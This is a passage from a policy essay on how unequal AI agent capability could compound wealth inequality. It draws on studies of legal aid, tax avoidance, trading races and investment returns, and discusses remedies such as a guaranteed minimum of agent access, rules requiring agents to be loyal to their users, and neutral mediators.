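All these trials compared having a lawyer with having little or no help. A rich person's advantage is more often having a better lawyer than the other side. In 2007, David Abrams and Albert Yoon compared more and less experienced public defenders in Las Vegas, whose office had assigned them to cases at random. Clients of a defender with ten years' experience spent 17% less time in prison or jail, on average, than clients of a first-year defender.

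### Tax advisers for the very rich

In *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that very large fortunes support a "wealth defense industry" of lawyers, accountants, lobbyists and think tanks that protects those fortunes from taxation. One of its products is the tax opinion letter, in which a professional firm argues that a client's way of avoiding tax is legal. A letter can cost up to $3 million.

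Between 1997 and 2001, the accounting firm KPMG sold tax shelters to 350 clients. The shelters used shell companies and artificial loans to create $8.4 billion in fake losses, which cut each client's taxes by an average of $8.3 million. Winters puts the price of a letter for these schemes at $350,000, so the average client saved about 24 times the price of the letter, before any other fees. Someone with a $50,000 tax bill couldn't have gained from such a letter, however good it was. A Senate investigation eventually exposed the scheme, KPMG paid a $456 million fine, and more than a dozen clients sued the firm over the taxes and penalties they then owed.

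Winters points out that even the ordinary rich do worse than the very rich. In 2007 the 400 Americans with the highest incomes paid less than 17% in income tax, while the top 1% paid nearly 24%. Similarly, Balkir, Saez, Yagan and Zucman (2025) estimate that the 400 richest Americans paid about 24% of their income in taxes of all kinds from 2018 to 2020, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for the people with the highest wages.

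Clever advisers account for only part of this gap. American law taxes the gain on a share only when its owner sells it, so a billionaire who holds on to shares can avoid tax without much advice. Lobbyists may have helped keep the law that way, but no one can say how much.

Illegal evasion also rises steeply with wealth. The Nation's *Agents of Inequality* reports that households with more than $40 million evade 25 to 30% of their taxes, about ten times the rate of the general population. The figures match a study by Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, who compared leaked records from a Swiss bank and a Panamanian law firm with Scandinavian tax data. Here too, opportunity matters as well as skill, since employees can hardly hide wages that their employers report to the tax authority.

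*Democracy's terrible secret*, Prospect's review of Winters's 2026 book, attributes the industry's success to complexity, secrecy and the placing of tax lawyers in government. A capable AI agent could help with complexity by reading the whole tax code and keeping track of a hundred shell companies. Secrecy depends more on what the law allows. In a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Winters described a 2021 American law that would have created a register of companies' true owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted 99.9% of companies from the law.

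### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known attempt to measure the political influence of the affluent is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes with those of people at the 90th percentile of income.

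The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. After Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of middle-income people seemed to have almost no effect.

This doesn't mean that middle-income people rarely got what they wanted. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90% of proposals. They disagreed on 185, and the affluent got their way on 53% of those. If each side had an equal chance of winning, a split at least that uneven would happen nearly half the time. The two groups' opinions are also so similar that it's hard to determine with any statistical method whose opinion the government was following.

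Neither analysis covers the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile made about $146,000 in 2012, a comfortable income but not enough to afford a tax opinion letter. Both analyses also weight every proposal equally, so an obscure tax rule worth billions to a few families counts no more than a symbolic one.

The rich and the very rich can want different things from the same tax. Winters describes a dispute over the American estate tax, drawing on a book by Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro. Many people worth between $5 million and $15 million wanted to exempt estates of their own size and would accept a higher rate on larger ones. The very rich wanted no estate tax or, failing that, a lower rate with a smaller exemption, and they won. Graetz and Shapiro thought campaign donations mattered little, and that decades of spending on think tanks that argued for lower taxes mattered more. Winters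 accepts that on many other questions the very rich have no common interest and their influence is small or cancels out.

### Races between fast traders

Trading firms provide the closest precedent for AI agents of unequal quality, because their computers already deal with one another without waiting for human input. Suppose a trader in London is offering a share for £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.01. The trader's computer tries to cancel the offer while other firms' computers try to buy the share first. They all receive the same news, so the outcome depends on which computer is fastest.

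Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often this happens. Ordinary market records show only successful orders and cancellations, so they leave out the traders who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts.

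Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day to trade shares in each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Winning was worth only about £2 on average, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable a second later. But the races made up 22% of all trading in those companies' shares. The researchers estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a plausible range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

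Other investors pay for this through slightly worse prices, which cost them about 42p for every £10,000 of shares traded. That is too little for most households to notice, but large investors trade enough to care. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They also made up 87% of the losers, so even the fastest firms could lose any particular race, though slower firms almost always lost. To stay in front, the firms have to keep spending on microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next to exchanges, and much of that spending only offsets what their rivals spend.

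Something similar could happen wherever a seller posts a fixed price and the first buyer gets the goods. If someone lists an antique chair worth £300 online for £50, a dealer's agent could buy it within a second, and the seller might never learn what it was worth. A dealer who made only £2 on each of a million underpriced items would make £2 million, even though nobody else lost much on any one of them.

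Most bargaining isn't a race like this. The traders also didn't need to judge the other side, because every machine could easily identify the right move. And a few specialised firms own the fast machines, so a millionaire who trades shares from home is as slow as everyone else.

Automation did not leave ordinary investors worse off overall, either. Trading became much cheaper after computers replaced people on trading floors, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge, and high-speed trading races offset only a small part of that saving. People with weak AI agents could similarly get better terms than they did before agents existed, but worse terms than people with strong agents.

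### Experts who can be copied

Human experts are scarce. The Housing Court trial had funding for two lawyers to spend half their time on full representation. At $300 an hour, the 12.4 hours that each person received would have cost $3,720, more than five months' rent for the average tenant in the trial. But a company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computing power allows, and a tenant's copy has the same legal knowledge as a landlord's.

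AI could also give one-shotters some of a repeat player's experience. Galanter noted that lawyers are repeat players, but expected the best ones to work mostly for clients who were repeat players too. A company whose agent had defended tenants in 100,000 eviction cases could learn which defences worked and how much landlords usually conceded, and every tenant who used the agent would benefit. But a landlord with 500 flats can accept losing one case if that helps with the others, while the agent would still have to do its best for each tenant and couldn't give up one tenant's home to get a better ruling for the rest.

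Some of what rich people buy from experts is hard for AI to copy. According to Winters, a tax opinion letter works partly by intimidating the tax authority's lawyers before they consider a prosecution. An AI model might write the same arguments, but the letter wouldn't carry the name of a firm that the authority would rather not fight. An AI subscription also wouldn't provide a lobbyist's friendships with officials. The rich could therefore keep these human advantages and have better agents as well.

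The scarcity of experts has also protected weaker parties in small disputes. A landlord who must pay a lawyer $300 to recover $100 from a tenant's deposit will usually drop the claim, but a cheap agent could pursue every such case. Health insurers began automating small decisions before AI agents existed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

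### AI in the hands of weaker parties

Patients have also started to use AI to challenge denied insurance claims. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in 2023 people appealed fewer than 1% of the claims denied by insurers on the federal government's insurance marketplace, but insurers reversed their decision in about 44% of those appeals.

Services such as Counterforce Health and Claimable now use AI to write these appeals, free or for a small fee. They report success rates of 70% or more, but their customers may have stronger cases than the average patient, and there is no control group to show what would have happened without the AI.

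Getting more people to appeal could matter more than writing better appeals. If patients appealed ten of every 1,000 denied claims and 44% of appeals succeeded, they would win about four reversals. A hundred appeals would win 44 at the same rate, though the additional cases might be weaker. A free AI agent is good enough to file these appeals if the insurer reads them fairly. But if the insurer uses its own AI to find a reason to reject each one, the quality of the patient's agent matters again.

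The evidence on AI in court is mostly individual cases. NBC News reported in 2025 that a tenant in Long Beach, California, who had lost an eviction trial, used the AI tools ChatGPT and Perplexity to prepare an appeal and won. She avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. But courts have also found AI-invented citations in hundreds of cases, many of them brought by people without lawyers, and judges have fined some of those responsible.

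The eviction studies suggest that help with the whole case might be more useful than help with a single form. In Massachusetts, a tenant who sent the landlord a formal request for information by the deadline automatically delayed the trial by two weeks. A free chatbot could explain this rule and fill in the form. But everyone in the District Court study got help with that form, and 62% of those not offered a lawyer still lost their homes. The tenants who did much better had someone to handle the whole case, including the motions and the negotiations with the landlord's lawyer. An AI agent might be able to do most of that work, but courts generally allow only a licensed lawyer to speak for someone else, so tenants would still have to speak for themselves in court.

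## Whether the advantage grows over time

Getting a better deal matters more if the proceeds help a person get the next one. A wealthier person can buy a better agent, earn a higher return by using it, and put that return toward the next agent. This widens the wealth gap only if the extra return exceeds the cost of the better agent, and only for as long as the extra return lasts.

### Cost and duration

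Suppose a better agent costs *c* dollars a year more than an ordinary one and adds *e* to the yearly return on its user's wealth. It pays for itself if the user has more than *c*/*e* dollars. The most expensive ChatGPT plan costs $5,760 a year more than the $20-a-month plan. If it added two percentage points to its user's return, which is a generous assumption, it would pay for itself on wealth above $288,000. For the same extra $5,760, someone with $50,000 would gain $1,000 a year and someone with $10 million would gain $200,000.

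If two fortunes grow at yearly rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, the ratio between them changes over *t* years by a factor of

((1 + *r*₁)/(1 + *r*₂))ᵗ.

With returns of 7% and 5%, the factor is about 1.76 after thirty years. A family with 100 times its neighbour's wealth would then have 176 times as much. If the edge disappears after three years and both families earn 5% from then on, the richer one ends up with only 106 times as much. The table also gives the factor for a smaller edge.

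| Duration of the edge | 5.5% against 5% | 7% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 10 years | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| 30 years | 1.15 | 1.76 |

A half-point edge in annual returns that lasts thirty years raises the wealth ratio more than a two-point edge that lasts three years. An edge that starts at two points and halves every year never raises the ratio by more than about 4%.

The gains researchers have measured in single deals would usually add much less than two points. Suppose a landlord's flats bring in 8% of their value in rent each year, leaving 5% after costs. An agent that gets 2% more rent raises the return from 5% to 5.16%, which makes the fortune about 5% larger after thirty years. A landlord who borrowed three quarters of the purchase price would gain four times as much on their own money, or 0.64 points.

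### What larger fortunes already earn

Rich people earned higher returns on their wealth long before they had AI agents. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues used tax records to measure returns across Norway's population from 2005 to 2015. Because Norway taxes wealth, these records cover what people own and owe as well as what they earn. Annual returns were about 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

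Those figures exaggerate the advantage of being rich, because many people near the bottom owe more than they own, and the interest on their debts makes their returns negative. A comparison higher up the wealth distribution is more useful. After adjusting for starting wealth, a dollar invested in 2004 had grown by the end of 2015 to about $1.50 for people who finished at the 75th percentile and $2.40 for those who finished in the top 0.1%, or roughly 3.8% and 8.3% a year. This comparison is still partly circular, because some people reached the top by earning high returns.

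The rich could earn more because they take more risk, because they have more to invest, or because they or their advisers invest more skilfully. An agent could help anyone invest more skilfully, but it couldn't help someone with $5,000 afford a large loss or get into a fund with a $1 million minimum.

Fagereng and colleagues found signs of all three causes. Investment risk, wealth and other measured characteristics explained about a third of the variation in people's returns. Including a fixed tendency for each person to do well or badly raised this to half. When they followed the same people as their wealth changed, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of wealth was associated with an 11-point increase in returns, so much of the 18-point gap seems to come from having more money and what people do with it. In a similar Swedish study, Bach, Calvet and Sodini attribute the higher returns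 of the rich mostly to risk, which would leave less for a better agent to add.

Fagereng and colleagues studied bank deposits to separate skill from risk, since the Norwegian government insured deposits up to about $260,000. Some people earned more interest than others year after year, partly because they chose banks that paid more. Even a free AI agent could find those banks for everybody, which would narrow the gap. But larger deposits also earned higher rates, and an agent can't get those rates for small savers by searching.

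Lasting differences in people's returns were far larger in private businesses (a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points a year) than in financial investments (1.3 points). An agent that helps run a company may therefore be able to raise returns much more than one that picks shares.

Small differences in skill also add up. With similar wealth and investments, people with an economics or business degree earned annual returns about 0.73 percentage points higher than people who had stopped at high school. Fagereng and colleagues calculate that the graduate would have about 25% more at retirement than the person who stopped at high school if both saved the same amount each year for forty years. At Norway's average return of 3.8%, the difference would be closer to 19%.

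People with more to invest also have more reason to become skilled at investing it. *Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality* (Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell, 2015) models people who choose over their lifetimes how much to save and how much to invest in financial knowledge, which helps them use their savings better. Better-educated people gain most from this knowledge because they tend to earn more, and American social insurance replaces a smaller share of high earners' pay in old age, so they need larger savings of their own. Lusardi and colleagues estimate that financial knowledge accounts for 30 to 40% of the inequality in wealth at retirement.

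That estimate comes from a model, but the reasoning also applies to AI agents, since good advice is worth more to someone with more money to invest. However, financial knowledge takes a person years to acquire, while an agent can supply much of it for $20 a month. Cheap agents could shrink this source of inequality if most of what people need to know is basic. If the useful knowledge is what other investors haven't yet found out, the rich will still pay more for it.

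### Investors who use AI

The best evidence on whether AI raises returns comes from hedge funds, which mostly manage money for institutions and wealthy people. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), Sheng, Sun and colleagues compared how the returns of different funds changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. After adjusting for risk, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4% more a year than those that didn't. Other kinds of investment funds gained nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Sheng and colleagues also found no significant gain for smaller and younger hedge funds.

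An edge of that size would be enough for the thirty-year calculation. It didn't come from exclusive access to a model, since anyone could use ChatGPT. Sheng and colleagues attribute it to ChatGPT's strength at analysing information about individual companies and to the funds' employees with AI skills, whom a small investor using the same model didn't have.

A study of earlier kinds of AI suggests the advantage may not last. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that AI-driven hedge funds did significantly better than others in their early years, but their lead mostly disappeared as AI-driven investing grew. The AI funds' returns also moved together more than those of other funds, perhaps because many made the same trades.

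The lead could shrink as other investors' agents catch up. Suppose an agent works out that a share selling for $10 is really worth $11. The investor it works for makes a dollar on each share bought at $10. When other investors' agents reach the same conclusion, they bid the price up to $11, and buyers no longer make the extra dollar.

A fortune can also be too large for a good strategy. If a strategy can make at most $2 million a year before its own trades move prices, it adds 20 percentage points to the return on $10 million but only 0.2 points to the return on $1 billion. The billionaire would need a hundred such strategies to match the smaller investor's percentage return, though running hundreds of agents might be a good way to find them.

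### Owning AI companies

The rich also gain from AI by owning shares in the companies that make it or profit from it, whether or not they use agents themselves. Fortune (2026), reporting a speech by Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, cites Federal Reserve data showing that the richest 1% of American households own nearly half of corporate equity. The poorer half, about 165 million people, owns $628 billion in shares, or roughly $3,800 each. If enthusiasm for AI lifted the stock market by 20%, people in that half would gain about $760 each on average. A later Fortune report adds that nearly 40% of Americans have no money in the stock market.

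In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) discusses ownership and use of AI separately. He describes a possible future in which a few AI companies dominate and the investment returns go mainly to their owners. He also suggests that workers who use the most advanced and expensive models might win out over those who use ordinary ones. In other futures he describes, AI could narrow the gaps by teaching people skills or creating better jobs.

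Only the advantage from using better models is part of the loop, but wealth statistics combine it with the gains from ownership. If the richest 1% pull further ahead during an AI boom, rising share prices could account for the entire increase in the gap. To measure the effect of better agents, researchers would have to compare people who hold similar investments but use agents of different quality.

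### A future without the need for workers

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more tools than workers could use, the tools became less valuable and wages rose. But if robots could replace workers, capital could produce goods without them, and rising wages would no longer counteract inequality.

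Trammell and Patel expect AI to do the investing in that world and everyone to get the best advice their budget can buy, so they don't expect the rich to be cleverer investors. The rich could still earn higher returns because the cost of advice may not rise in proportion to the amount invested. If $1 million of research by AI agents adds two percentage points to a year's return, it pays for itself only on fortunes above $50 million.

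Rich investors also have more to choose from. Trammell and Patel calculate that companies whose shares the public can't buy held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A new company's value often lies in secret technology, which a large investor can pay experts to examine but a small saver can't. AI might reduce this advantage by making such companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. A hundred thousand people with $10,000 each could pool $1 billion and share the cost of the research. Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns could shrink or grow, but doubt that it will vanish.

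Others who imagine the same future expect equal returns. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone would have about equally good AI advisers, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. The ratio between rich and poor would stay the same indefinitely, and nobody could catch up by working or starting a business.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would ever take nearly all income, and argues that its share might climb to 70% or 80% and stop. Capital can keep accumulating without limit only if it always earns enough to cover its loss of value and make saving worthwhile. Savers might want 3% a year, and the most advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better hardware appears. The hardware would then have to earn 33% a year, however much of it already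 existed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects on different grounds in *Dos Capital* (2026). He thinks the forecast depends on the unstated assumptions that people would still control machines far more capable than themselves, and that the machines would respect human property. If those assumptions are wrong, he considers the division of wealth among people a minor problem. Even if they are right, he sees little harm in others owning vastly more, except that great wealth can give people power.

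The loop doesn't depend on who is right about that distant future, since a richer investor can earn a higher return than a poorer one even in an economy full of jobs. But how far apart people end up depends heavily on whether they still earn wages. Suppose one person has $10 million growing at 7% a year, and another has $100,000 growing at 5% and saves $20,000 a year from a salary. After thirty years they have about $76 million and $1.76 million. The ratio of their wealth has fallen from 100 to 43, even though the richer person had the better return and spent nothing. Without the salary, it would have risen to 176.

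### Turnover, taxes and heirs

Because cheap agents catch up with expensive ones, no single model gives its user an edge for thirty years. But a rich person can keep buying the newest model, and a two-point edge renewed every year compounds like a permanent one. Rapid turnover would stop this compounding only if the newest agent stopped earning more than an older one, which could happen if crowded strategies drove returns down. Turnover does make some advantages expensive to keep. If a family spends $1 million on its own AI hardware, the hardware loses about $300,000 of its value in the first year at Albrecht's rate, and the family must recover that loss before it gains anything.

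Taxes slow the loop too. A 30% tax on investment income would reduce returns of 7% and 5% to 4.9% and 3.5%, and the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.50 over thirty years instead of 1.76. A 2% yearly tax on only large fortunes would remove almost all of the advantage. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't escape it by investing elsewhere. Albrecht replies that people can also avoid the tax by saving less, which would leave firms with less equipment, so workers would produce and earn less. Better agents may also help the rich avoid tax, which would raise their returns even if they invested no better.

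Family fortunes have often stopped growing when their owners died, because the heirs spent the money or managed it badly. In Norway, skill at earning high returns passes only weakly from parent to child. Children whose fathers ranked ten percentiles higher for investment returns ranked only about 1.6 percentiles higher themselves, and the children of the most successful investors quickly fell back towards the average.

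Agents could weaken this check on inherited wealth. An heir with no talent for business could keep using the family's agents, with their instructions and records of every past deal. The models would be out of date within a few years, but the heir could transfer the records to newer models. Trammell and Patel also expect more families to use trusts that prevent heirs from spending the capital.

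## Ways to separate agent capability from wealth

A tax on capital acts after the rich have turned better agents into money. Other proposals would act earlier, by giving poorer people better agents, changing the rules for dealings between agents of unequal strength, or limiting how many agents one person can use.

### A guaranteed minimum

Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, a right for everyone to have an agent good enough to make a real difference. Richer people could still have better agents or more of them. The idea builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that justice concerns the distribution of "primary goods", such as income and basic liberties, which people need whatever else they want from life. Agents might count as primary goods because they help with almost any goal. The proposal weakens the second link, that capability follows wealth, by raising the capability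 of the people at the bottom.

A government could run its own agent or pay for private ones. Krier compares a baseline agent to a public defender, the lawyer the state provides for defendants who can't afford one. He suggests vouchers like those Swedish families use to choose a school. They would be generous for health care, education and democratic decisions, but wouldn't cover inessential uses such as a dispute over lawn ornaments. Because somebody would have to decide which uses are essential, he also considers giving everyone the same basic allocation of computing power to use as they like.

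South Korea and Malta both started programmes of this kind in 2026. In July, South Korea invited bids to run a free chatbot and public-service agent for all 52 million of its people until 2030, as Stan reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026). Half of the models have to be Korean. Bahk's *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (2026) quotes the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, who wants the country to treat AI as a right, not a luxury. According to TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026), the government chose three groups of companies in August, with a test version due in September and a wider launch later that year.

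The Korean service is meant to have no usage limit, and Nam's *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (2026) reports doubts about the cost of the tokens. At $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus, covering everyone would cost about $12.5 billion a year. The government could pay much less by using cheaper models, but people would get weaker agents.

Malta gives people a commercial product instead. Under a deal with OpenAI announced in May, citizens and residents can get a free year of ChatGPT Plus after taking an online course, as Min reported in *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* (2026). The government's page on the scheme, *AI for All*, lists three required core modules. Plus now includes Dots, so people who finish the course may get a personal agent as well as a chatbot. Even with the same agent, people can get very different results, a problem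 that the course addresses and free access alone would not.

When the free year ends, people who have come to rely on ChatGPT will have to start paying or get used to another product. Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition, which might make inequality worse. Vouchers that people can spend with any provider reduce that risk. An agent run by the government creates a different problem in disputes with the government, because someone appealing a benefits cut, for example, would have to trust an agent run by the government that made the cut.

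A minimum level of agent capability works best for using services. If a family qualifies for housing benefit, an agent that fills in the form correctly gets them the money, even if a neighbour has a better agent. In a contest, the family also needs to keep up with its rivals. In the simplest kind of contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the useful work done, so a family whose rival's agents do three times as much wins 25% of the time. A free agent twice as good as the family's old one would raise that to 40%, but if the rival then doubled its own effort, the family's chance would fall back to 25%.

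Raising the minimum far enough to close the gap would be very expensive. On the invented scale used earlier, a subsidy that raised someone's monthly budget from $20 to $200 would add five points to their agent's score but leave it 12 points behind a $50,000 buyer's. For 52 million people, the extra $180 a month would cost about $112 billion a year.

### Agents that answer to their users

Guaranteeing people a free agent does little for them if the agent serves someone else. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish platform agents, which serve the technology companies that control them, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. They expect most early agents to be platform agents, because the big platforms already have the users and the data. An agent that has learned a person's habits over several years is also hard to replace,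 and a company could use that knowledge to manipulate the person.

An agent advocate might run on its user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support capable open models and affordable computing power, because for some time the best agents will probably need more computing power than a home device can provide. They also want common technical standards and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. Agents that are loyal to their users would weaken the second link, because steering by sellers probably harms users of free agents most.

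The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would turn part of this case into law (analysed by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large platforms would have to let people's chosen agents shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the people themselves. Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and their agents would have to follow the user's instructions and avoid profiting at the user's expense. Users couldn't waive these duties, so a provider couldn't offer a free agent in exchange for permission to steer its user towards the highest bidder.

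Under these rules, an agent couldn't send its user to a $108 hotel room to earn a commission when a similar room cost $100. It could still earn some commissions as long as it didn't put them ahead of the user's interests, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the draft published in June. If both rooms cost $100, it could presumably choose the one that paid a commission. The agent would also have to keep a record of its actions and give it to the user, which would make steering easier to prove.

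The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers away from targeted advertising and towards subscriptions. Poor households might then have to pay for a loyal agent, so a loyalty rule would work better alongside vouchers. The bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, also leaves open who pays for an agent's mistakes, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

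Without a law like this, platforms have a lot of power to keep agents out. Amazon has sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Companies that build agent advocates would also be tempted to take sellers' money, and might do so once they had enough users. Even perfect loyalty wouldn't close the capability gap, since a landlord's agent would be just as loyal to the landlord.

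### Matching agents and disclosing their quality

A rule could instead break the third link, that stronger agents win better deals, by changing what happens when unequal agents meet. Kapoor and colleagues propose that agents carry digital credentials that state what an agent can do, what model it runs on and who is accountable for it. Agents would trade through clearinghouses, independent services that check these credentials and watch for fraud. People could then tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents.

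Refusing to deal with people who have stronger agents works only for those who can choose whom they deal with. Someone who wants a second-hand bike can ignore sellers with stronger agents, but a tenant who wants to renew a lease has only one landlord. To help the tenant, a law would have to make the landlord use a weaker agent or pay for the tenant to have a stronger one.

Matching equally capable agents can be costly even for the person buying the bike. Suppose the best offer from an equally matched seller is $50. Another seller would accept $40, but has a stronger agent that would negotiate the price up to $44. The buyer would still save $6 by dealing with the stronger agent.

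Equal capability is also hard to define. Liang and Xu found that the strongest models from different companies divided the surplus very unevenly, so two agents with similar general scores may still be badly matched. A landlord could send a certified weak agent to the negotiation while a hundred stronger ones worked out what it should say. Pattison and colleagues mention credentials and baseline services as remedies for unequal agents, but they don't expect an easy solution.

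Disclosure requires less of the stronger side. Participants in Project Deal couldn't reliably tell when a weaker model had represented them, so a rule could require agents to warn their users before a large deal if the other side's agent is much stronger. The user could then pay for a better agent for that one deal, ask a person for advice or look elsewhere. Such warnings would need reliable measurements of agent capability. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks and testing how agents of different quality perform against one another.

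Disclosure could backfire if both sides see the comparison, because a dealer's agent may make a worse offer when told that its opponent is weak. A clearinghouse could warn only the weaker side, though a dealer who gets no warning might still guess the result. People may also stop reading warnings that appear before every purchase. Kapoor and colleagues cite website cookie notices as an example of a privacy rule that achieved little.

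### Standard terms and neutral mediators

If every landlord in a city had to use the same lease and charge the advertised rent, a better agent would have little to negotiate. But these rules would also prevent deals that suit both sides, such as a lower rent for a tenant who looks after the garden.

Posted prices can shut out people with less money. Suppose a seller has items that are each worth $20 to the seller. Half the customers would pay up to $30 and the other half only $22. A posted price of $30 earns an average profit of $5 per customer, while $22 earns $2. The seller therefore charges $30, and the poorer customers go without. If the seller could haggle, some of them might buy the item for $21.

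A neutral mediator could influence which agents people bring to a negotiation while still leaving room for bargaining. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) treats the choice of an agent as a game that people play before their agents meet. If each person chooses the agent that suits them best, both may end up worse off than if they had chosen differently.

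In one example, two parties each choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient and gives the second party more power, but it costs money. Without a mediator, both parties choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If a mediator bans the tool, the first party's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls to 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, so a mediator who aims for the largest total can make equal payoffs unequal.

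Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from real bargaining between 13 models. When they restricted both sides to Google's Gemini models, the combined payoff rose by about 11%. In another scheme, a platform recommended a pair of models and gave vouchers, such as discounts on computing power, only if both sides followed the recommendation. This scheme raised the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff.

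The restriction helped only after an outdated Gemini model was also excluded. If that model had been available, both sides might have chosen it and done worse than with no mediator. All the models are now old. Both schemes aimed for the largest total payoff, though Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could aim for equal payoffs instead.

Restricting the choice of models weakens the first link as well as the third, since money can't buy an advantage from a model that nobody may use in that market. But the stronger side would have to accept the restriction, and it could take its business elsewhere. The mediator also may not be neutral. The obvious candidate for mediator is the company that runs the market, which has a reason to recommend its own AI models if it sells any.

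### Krier's bargaining at scale

Krier's proposal is the most hopeful answer to the fourth link, that stronger agents organise better, because cheap agents would also help large groups of ordinary people reach a deal.

Suppose a factory's fumes cost each of 10,000 residents $50 a year, or $500,000 in total, and a filter would cost the factory $200,000 a year. The residents could pay for the filter and be $300,000 better off. At the rates used earlier for approaching 10,000 people, paying staff to sign everyone up would use up the whole $300,000. Agents would cost $5,000, leaving the residents $295,000 better off in the first year. The agents don't need to be highly capable, because the gain comes from making a deal that used to be too expensive to arrange.

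Krier imagines such deals happening all the time. A family with an asthmatic child could ask a high price for letting diesel trucks use its street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay or choose another route. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. Krier would keep some decisions, such as those about the character of a neighbourhood, out of the market and give each person's agent an equal vote on them, regardless of wealth.

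Somebody still has to decide who starts with which right. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents pay for the filter, but if the residents have a right to clean air, the factory pays. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, where the rich may already have more influence. Each resident may also be tempted to let the neighbours pay, since a filter would clean the air for everybody, and an agent loyal to that resident might even recommend this.

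When a project needs every neighbour's consent, one person can hold out for an unreasonable price. Krier suggests that homeowners form a "bargaining club". Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer, with the same payment for everyone. If three neighbours would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000, the club would have to ask for $5,000 each, or $15,000 in total.

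Krier argues that people would do best to be honest, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment. In this example, that is true of the first two neighbours as long as they stay below $5,000. It isn't true of the third, because the third neighbour's figure sets the price. If the third neighbour enters $6,000 and the developer can afford $18,000, all three get $1,000 more. Krier's remedy is to charge people who name very high prices a regular fee based on those prices. That would discourage bluffing, but it would be hard on a pensioner with little cash who really doesn't want to move.

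### Pooled agents and the people who run them

Poorer people can also share the cost of one strong agent. If a thousand tenants of the same company each put in $20 a month, their joint agent would score 61.5 on the invented scale, two points below a $50,000 agent. Pooling therefore weakens the second link as well as the fourth, but only for negotiations the members have in common, so a tenant getting divorced would still need a separate agent.

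Unions and buying groups already stop divide-and-conquer offers by having one negotiator speak for everyone, as long as the members give up the right to make separate deals.

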